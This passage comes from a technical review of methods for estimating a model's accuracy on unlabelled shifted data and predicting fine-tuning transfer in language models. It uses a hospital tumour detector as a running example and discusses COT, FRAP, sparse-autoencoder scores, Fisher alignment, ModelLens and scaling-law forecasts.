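- The other three get a healthy label, at a cost of 0.9 each.
- The two low predictions get a healthy label, at a cost of 0.1 each.

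The total cost is 3.4, and the estimated error is 34%. If five of the ten patients really have tumours, at least three of the eight alarms must be false, so the true error cannot be below 30%. A variant called COTT measures the share of costs above a threshold, which it sets on the source data much as ATC does. On 11 datasets, the two methods had estimation errors up to three times lower than those of earlier methods.

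Zang and colleagues recently applied essentially the same two calculations, under the names POT and TPOT, to radar detectors at sea. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 hourly recordings, and tested each on the other 70. The estimates were off by 2.2 to 9.5 points, depending on the method and the number of classes. Methods based on confidence or importance weighting were off by 27 to 38 points. (These averages give equal weight to each range of true error, so the many easy recordings do not dominate.)

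This success depends on the class frequencies staying about the same, which Zang and colleagues assume for their radar data. The method would fail badly if the detector moved from the screening clinic to the cancer centre. A perfect, fully confident detector would report tumours in 90% of the centre's patients, but only 10% of the source labels are tumours, so COT would estimate an error of 80% when the true error is zero. If the share of flagged scans changes, the class frequencies may have changed too, and counting the tumours in a random labelled sample would show whether they have.

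Optimal transport can also rank detectors without estimating their accuracy. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport*, match target images to labelled source images by their features and by the classifier's predictions. Over several unseen domains, the resulting distance had an average correlation of -0.86 with a model's accuracy, compared with -0.36 for the uncertainty of its predictions. When the distance was used to choose among network designs, the correlation was only -0.51.

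### A second opinion from a foundation model

All the methods so far depend on models trained on the source data, which may share the same blind spots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add predictions from a foundation model, a network trained on a very broad collection of data. They use CLIP or a similar network, SigLIP. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

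1. Rescale the foundation model's probabilities so that, over the target images, they resemble the tested model's as closely as possible.
2. Average the two predictions for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's prediction matches this average.
4. Set a threshold on the source data, as in ATC, and count the target images below it as errors.

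Suppose the detector gives a tumour probability of 0.9 and the foundation model, after rescaling, gives 0.3. With weights of 0.56 and 0.44, the weighted average is 0.64, and the score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.61. If the foundation model had given 0.7, the score would have been 0.75. A disagreement therefore lowers the score, even though the detector is equally confident in both cases.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 combinations of dataset and shift, with models saved at different stages of training. The average errors were:

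| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 |
| GDE | 14.9 |

FRAP with CLIP was the best method on six of the 18 combinations, including all four based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its average error on those four was 5.2 points, compared with 12.0 for COTT. On the other 14, COTT had the lower average error, at 5.2 points compared with 6.9 for FRAP with CLIP. The older methods' errors also depend heavily on the test. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, ATC was off by more than 12 points in this comparison but by only about three in its original paper.

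The foundation model may contribute less than one would expect from the design. When Li and colleagues replaced its predictions with random ones, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Rescaling does not always help either. SigLIP with a fixed scale had an error of 5.7 points, lower than that of any method in the table.

FRAP assumes that the foundation model performs better than chance on the task and makes different mistakes from the tested model. A hospital can check the first assumption on its labelled source scans. If CLIP does no better than guessing on breast ultrasound, its predictions are of little use. The hospital needs labels to find mistakes that both models make on the new scans, so the best scans to label are those on which the two models confidently agree.

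A different approach is to learn from the past performance of other models. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator on many models whose accuracy under various shifts is known. The evaluator then predicts a new model's accuracy from the differences between that model's training data and the unlabelled target. This assumes that the new model and the new shift resemble those the evaluator was trained on. Garg and colleagues had found that a simpler version, which fitted a line to the results of earlier shifts, did worse than ATC when the target contained new kinds of object. Fitting the line reduced the error of a confidence-based estimate from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC reached 10.2 without it.

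### Adding a small labelled sample

With 100 randomly chosen labelled scans, the hospital can estimate the detector's accuracy without any of these assumptions. If the true accuracy is 64%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. The unlabelled scans can make this estimate more precise. Suppose 74% of 10,000 target scans lie above the ATC threshold. Among the 100 labelled scans, 75 lie above it and 65 predictions are correct, so ATC overestimates accuracy by ten points on this sample. Subtracting ten points from 74% gives a corrected estimate of 64%. With the mix of mistakes in the earlier example, the standard error of this corrected estimate is about 4.1 points, the same as if the hospital had labelled a third more scans.

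This approach is called prediction-powered inference. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that one must correct for any difference between the inputs of the labelled and unlabelled examples. If the hospital has labels only for patients who had a biopsy, the correction may be wrong for other patients.

A labelled sample can also show where the detector fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such a sample to train a second model that predicts whether the existing classifier is correct. This can be easier than retraining the classifier, for instance when the target labels contain random errors. The second model then has to learn only a single error rate, while a retrained classifier might fit the errors.

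A model can do well on average and still miss many tumours if tumours are rare, so the hospital may want a guarantee for each class. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels this takes when each patient gets a list of plausible diagnoses. Suppose the lists should contain the true diagnosis for at least 90% of tumour patients and 90% of healthy ones, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that both hold. Their procedure then needs at least 42 labelled scans of each class, because with fewer it puts that class on every list. If 10% of patients have a tumour, finding 42 of them takes about 420 randomly chosen scans.

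## Predicting transfer in language models

A language model can draft a discharge letter, answer a question about drug doses and check a calculation, all with the same weights. If a hospital fine-tunes the model to write radiology reports, the training changes those weights and may improve or damage its other abilities. The hospital then needs to predict how performance will change on each kind of task, as well as how well the model will perform on the hospital's own data.

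In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%. But on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, its score fell by 9.8% in engineering and 6.4% in chemistry. Even its mathematics score there fell by 2.9%.

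Text outputs also make the older scores impractical. LEEP and LogME compare a model's predictions or features with a short list of target classes. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries, and LogME would need a separate regression for each entry.

### Features that worked examples shift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to predict which subjects fine-tuning will affect. This is a small network trained to convert a language model's internal numbers into a much longer list of features and then reconstruct the original numbers from them. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time, and each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a mathematical definition. The autoencoder for Qwen had 28,672 features.

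Fine-tuning on LIMO changed a small share of the model's features, and the 100 most-changed features accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the most-changed features made accuracy in mathematics drop quickly, while switching off random features did little harm.

The team's score, called STS, predicts these features before any training. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. The method has four steps:

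1. Record the features while the model reads questions from the training set.
2. Put two worked solutions from the training set in front of each question and record the features again.
3. Select the 100 features with the largest average squared change. Call this set $D$.
4. Measure how strongly the features in $D$ respond to questions from another subject.

The last step comes in two versions:

$$\mathrm{STS}_{\mathrm{act}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\in D} h_j(x)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{STS}_{\mathrm{ICL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\in D}\big(h_j(c,x)-h_j(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

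$h_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ on a question $x$ from the other subject, and $c$ is five worked examples from that subject. Suppose $D$ contains one feature for algebra and one for units of measurement. If their average activities are 3 and 2 on engineering questions but 0.5 and 0 on law questions, the first version scores engineering 5 and law 0.5, so it predicts a larger change in engineering.

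For LIMO, 57 of the 100 selected features were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 for a set of programming problems and 57 for a set of health dialogues. Features that vary a lot with any prompt may explain some of the overlap, but they can't explain all of it. A language model labelled features by subject, and 63 of 100 mathematics features were among the 500 that the worked examples shifted most, compared with 7 of 100 programming features.

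The table gives the correlation between each version of the score and the size of the change across MMLU-Pro subjects, for three models fine-tuned on LIMO.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the features | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Response to worked examples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The second version's correlation exceeds 0.7 for all three models. For Qwen, a plain similarity between the model's internal numbers on LIMO and on each subject reached a correlation of only 0.11, so the choice of features matters. However, the correlations cover only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise them. For instance, if both quantities followed bell curves, keeping only the four largest and four smallest of 14 changes would raise a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.7. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

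STS predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little in these tests, because nearly all changes were losses, and Llama's results fell in all 14 subjects. But Gemma's mathematics result rose by 1.4% while its health result fell by 1.5%, and even a perfectly accurate STS would be almost the same for both subjects. A high STS for a subject is therefore a reason for a hospital to retest the model on it.

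A developer could also add training data for the subjects at risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to LIMO, using Qwen's own earlier answers as the solutions. They divided the questions between the two subjects in proportion to the subjects' scores. The resulting model preserved its performance in both subjects about equally well, and its gain in mathematics shrank only from 6.6 to 5.4 points.

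The score performed poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying given solutions. Worked examples predicted far fewer of the features that this training changed. When the team used the features that had actually changed, the correlation was strong again, but finding those features requires training the model first.

### Choosing training data by comparing updates

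STS starts from one training set and predicts which subjects it will affect. A hospital with few reports of its own may have the opposite problem, of choosing among several outside collections to train on. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, measures how useful a source $s$ is for a target $t$ by its normalized transfer:

$$U = \frac{L_0 - L_s}{\max\{L_0 - L_t,\ 0.01\}}$$

Each $L$ is a log-perplexity on the target text, which is the model's average cross-entropy per token. $L_0$ is the value for the original model, $L_s$ for the model trained on the source, and $L_t$ for the model trained on the target itself. If these are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5 for radiology reports, training on the source lowers log-perplexity by 0.4 and training on the target lowers it by 0.5, so $U$ is 0.8. A negative $U$ means training on the source makes the model worse on the target text. The minimum of 0.01 keeps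 the denominator from becoming tiny when training on the target barely helps.

Measuring $U$ takes a training run for every source. Sweeney instead predicts which source is best from Fisher alignment, which measures whether two datasets would change the weights of the model's final layer in similar ways. The update from one token depends on two lists of numbers. The activation $a$ is what enters the final layer. The error $e$ is the predicted probability of every token in the vocabulary, minus 1 for the correct token. For random examples from datasets $i$ and $j$, the alignment is

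$$A(i,j) = \frac{\langle F_i,F_j\rangle}{\|F_i\|\,\|F_j\|}, \qquad \langle F_i,F_j\rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[(a\cdot a')^2\,(e\cdot e')^2\right]$$

It is 1 when the updates have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common.

For example, two datasets might contain the same questions, one with the answers "Yes" and "No" and the other with "True" and "False". The activations just before the answer are identical, so the datasets match perfectly on a score based on activations alone. If the model's output is restricted to the two permitted answers in each case, the errors involve different tokens, so $e\cdot e'$ is zero, which makes the alignment zero.

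Because of the squares, the formula doesn't distinguish an update from its opposite. If both datasets use "Yes" and "No" but give opposite answers, the errors in this simplified case lie along the same line, so the alignment is 1 even though training on one dataset would undo training on the other.

Storing the necessary statistics of the errors exactly would take 61 GiB per dataset for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, compresses each dataset to 4,096 numbers, or 16 KB. Each number is an average over examples of

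$$(r\cdot a)(q\cdot e)(r'\cdot a)(q'\cdot e)$$

where $r$, $q$, $r'$ and $q'$ are lists of random signs. If one multiplies this quantity for two examples and averages over the random signs, the result is exactly $(a\cdot a')^2(e\cdot e')^2$.

Sweeney tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 text domains, choosing among 24 sources for each. The training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed.

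| Way of choosing | Best source chosen | Average share of the best source's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% | 98.4% |
| Activations only | 46.3% | 98.4% |
| Errors only | 41.3% | 97.7% |
| Most similar perplexity | 28% | not reported |
| Random choice | 4.2% | 14.8% |

These figures overstate how well the scores predict transfer, because the 100 domains are slices of only eight datasets, such as film reviews and news articles. A typical list of 24 sources includes about three slices of the target's own dataset. If the best source always came from that dataset, picking one of its slices at random would be right about 43% of the time. The test therefore mainly shows that the scores can be used to find text of the same kind, which a hospital could do by reading a few pages.

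A second test kept the questions and the prompt the same and changed only the answer words, as in the example above. Activations could not distinguish the five sources for each target, so choosing a source by activations was right 20% of the time, as expected by chance. Choosing by Fisher alignment was right in 36 of 54 cases, and choosing by the errors alone was right in 39. In both tests, one of the two components did about as well as the full alignment or slightly better, but the component differed between tests. The advantage of Fisher alignment is that users don't need to know beforehand which component matters.

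### Ranking models from leaderboard records

The hospital must also choose a model to fine-tune from the hundreds of thousands in public collections. *ModelLens* ranks models without running any of them. It learns from 1.62 million published results for about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, covering text, images and speech. To rank models for a new dataset, it needs only a description of the data, the task and the measure of performance.

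Apart from a scaling factor, a model's score is the sum of two terms:

$$s = s_{\text{prior}}(\text{size, family}) + s_{\text{residual}}(\text{model, dataset, task, measure})$$

The first term estimates a model's general strength from its number of weights and its family, such as Llama or Qwen. The second adjusts this estimate for the dataset and metric. An accuracy on one dataset can't be compared with an F1-score on another, so ModelLens learns mainly from how models rank on the same dataset, task and metric. One part of its training loss is $-\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores ModelLens gives to the model that did better and the one that did worse. This loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the better model's score is higher by 2. The identities of some models and datasets are hidden during training so that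 ModelLens learns to use their descriptions.

| New to ModelLens | Weighted tau | Best model ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Some results for known models and datasets | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| 609 datasets | 0.75 | 26.6% |
| 375 models | 0.40 | 0.9% |

ModelLens ranks models well overall on new datasets, but some of this success comes from recognising models that are strong everywhere, as with the fixed order for image models. In another test on new datasets, ModelLens reached a weighted tau of 0.82. Matrix factorization, a simpler method, reached 0.73 without any description of the dataset, presumably by relying on the models' general strength.

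ModelLens did much worse with unfamiliar model families. When its developers left 13 language-model families out of training, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, the weighted tau for ranking them was -0.08. A version trained on these families reached only 0.16 on the same test. The best model was ranked in the top ten in 78% of cases, but the average case had only about 18 models, so a random list of ten would often have included it too. The records are therefore least helpful for new families that haven't been widely tested.

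On eight image datasets, ModelLens averaged a weighted tau of 0.37 without running the candidate models, compared with 0.23 for LogME and 0.15 for LEEP. Adding features from one pass of each candidate over the target data raised ModelLens's average to 0.61. A hospital could therefore use the records to shorten a list of thousands of models, then run the remaining ones on its own data.

The developers also used ModelLens to choose a group of language models for a system that sends each question to one of them. On a set of search-engine questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.8% with the original group to 52.4%. But replacing older models with newer ones of the same family and similar size raised it to 50.8%, so most of the gain did not require a learned ranking.

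*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) considers a similar choice among models that handle both images and text, when the user can describe the task but has no target images. It evaluates methods by regret. Its own method chooses a model based on regret on earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose descriptions resemble that of the new task.

A model's results on one kind of task can be a poor guide to its ability on another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts of models at work in one domain to predict their ability in another. Transcripts of tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as coding, predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. But mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with 18 times the error of coding transcripts, and science transcripts with 11 times the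 error. A hospital choosing a model for a long administrative task should therefore not base the choice on exam results.

### Small models as stand-ins

Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each of several mixtures and testing it before fine-tuning. This saves computation, but it assumes that results before fine-tuning predict results after it, and that a small model responds to the data as a large one would.

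Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined both assumptions in *The Magic Correlations*. They pre-trained models with 240 million and one billion weights on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference works, then fine-tuned each model on the same instructions. For each of 20 tests, they correlated accuracy before fine-tuning with accuracy afterward across the nine mixtures.

| Test | What the model must do | 240 million | 1 billion |
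|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Complete a description of an everyday situation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| MNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | -0.34 | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | -0.31 | 0.32 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | -0.07 | -0.43 |
| Average of all 20 | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

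A mixture that gives a high HellaSwag result before fine-tuning almost certainly gives one afterwards, since even the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is 0.95. For WinoGrande, the result before fine-tuning is of little use at either size. The correlation changes from -0.31 to 0.32 between the two sizes, but this may be chance, because with only nine mixtures the 95% confidence intervals are about -0.81 to 0.45 and -0.44 to 0.81.

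Each correlation in the HellaSwag result compares a model with a later version of itself at the same size, so the result does not show that a small model can be used to choose data for a large one. Fan and colleagues found a clear case where the better choice of data depended on model size. Replacing ordinary web pages with FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational content, raised the small models' accuracy on tests like MNLI by 5.0 points but lowered the larger models' accuracy by 4.4. On science tests, it raised accuracy at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

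Choosing data by a single reliable test, such as HellaSwag, might produce a model that is good at little else, because data mixtures that improved one test of everyday reasoning often worsened others. Fan and colleagues recommend trying each mixture at several sizes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes choosing tests by their signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gap between good and bad models' scores with how much scores fluctuate during training. Some tests have no signal at small scale, because only large models do better than chance.

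### Extrapolating to the full run

Several small runs can show a trend, which one can extend to the full run. The usual assumption is a power law, in which the error after training on $n$ examples is

$$\epsilon(n) = \epsilon_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The constant $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 reports and measures errors of 24%, 18% and 15%. The first doubling removes six percentage points and the second removes three. Under a power law, each further doubling removes half as much as the one before, so the predicted error is 12.75% for 8,000 reports and 12% for unlimited data.

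Small measurement errors have a large effect on such a forecast. If the third error were 14%, the predicted error for 8,000 reports would be 9.6%, and if it were 16%, 15.1%. With 500 test reports, the standard error of that measurement is about 1.6 points, so the hospital could not tell these cases apart. Additional small runs and a larger test set would improve the forecast more than a complex formula would.

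Developers have more data to fit when they forecast the results of pre-training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted power laws to smaller runs and predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below three points. It excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because their results were too noisy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that power laws hold even for models with a few million weights if each run is tuned carefully, but advised caution in extrapolating from them.

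A power law fails when performance levels off early or gets worse with more training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns how accuracy tends to develop by training on the histories of many models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data.

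In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs. It estimates a run's final result from measurements available before the full run begins. They collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held out 370 for testing. The predictions had a typical error of 1.47 points, and 95.1% were within three points of the true result. They were more accurate than extrapolations from the early part of each run.

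The predictor is accurate enough to justify cancelling a run that would make the model eight points worse, but not to choose between two runs that differ by one point. It has also been tested on only one base model. A company that fine-tunes the same model for many customers could collect enough runs to build such a predictor. A hospital with one set of reports would do better to fine-tune two or three models and test each on all the tasks the hospital cares about.
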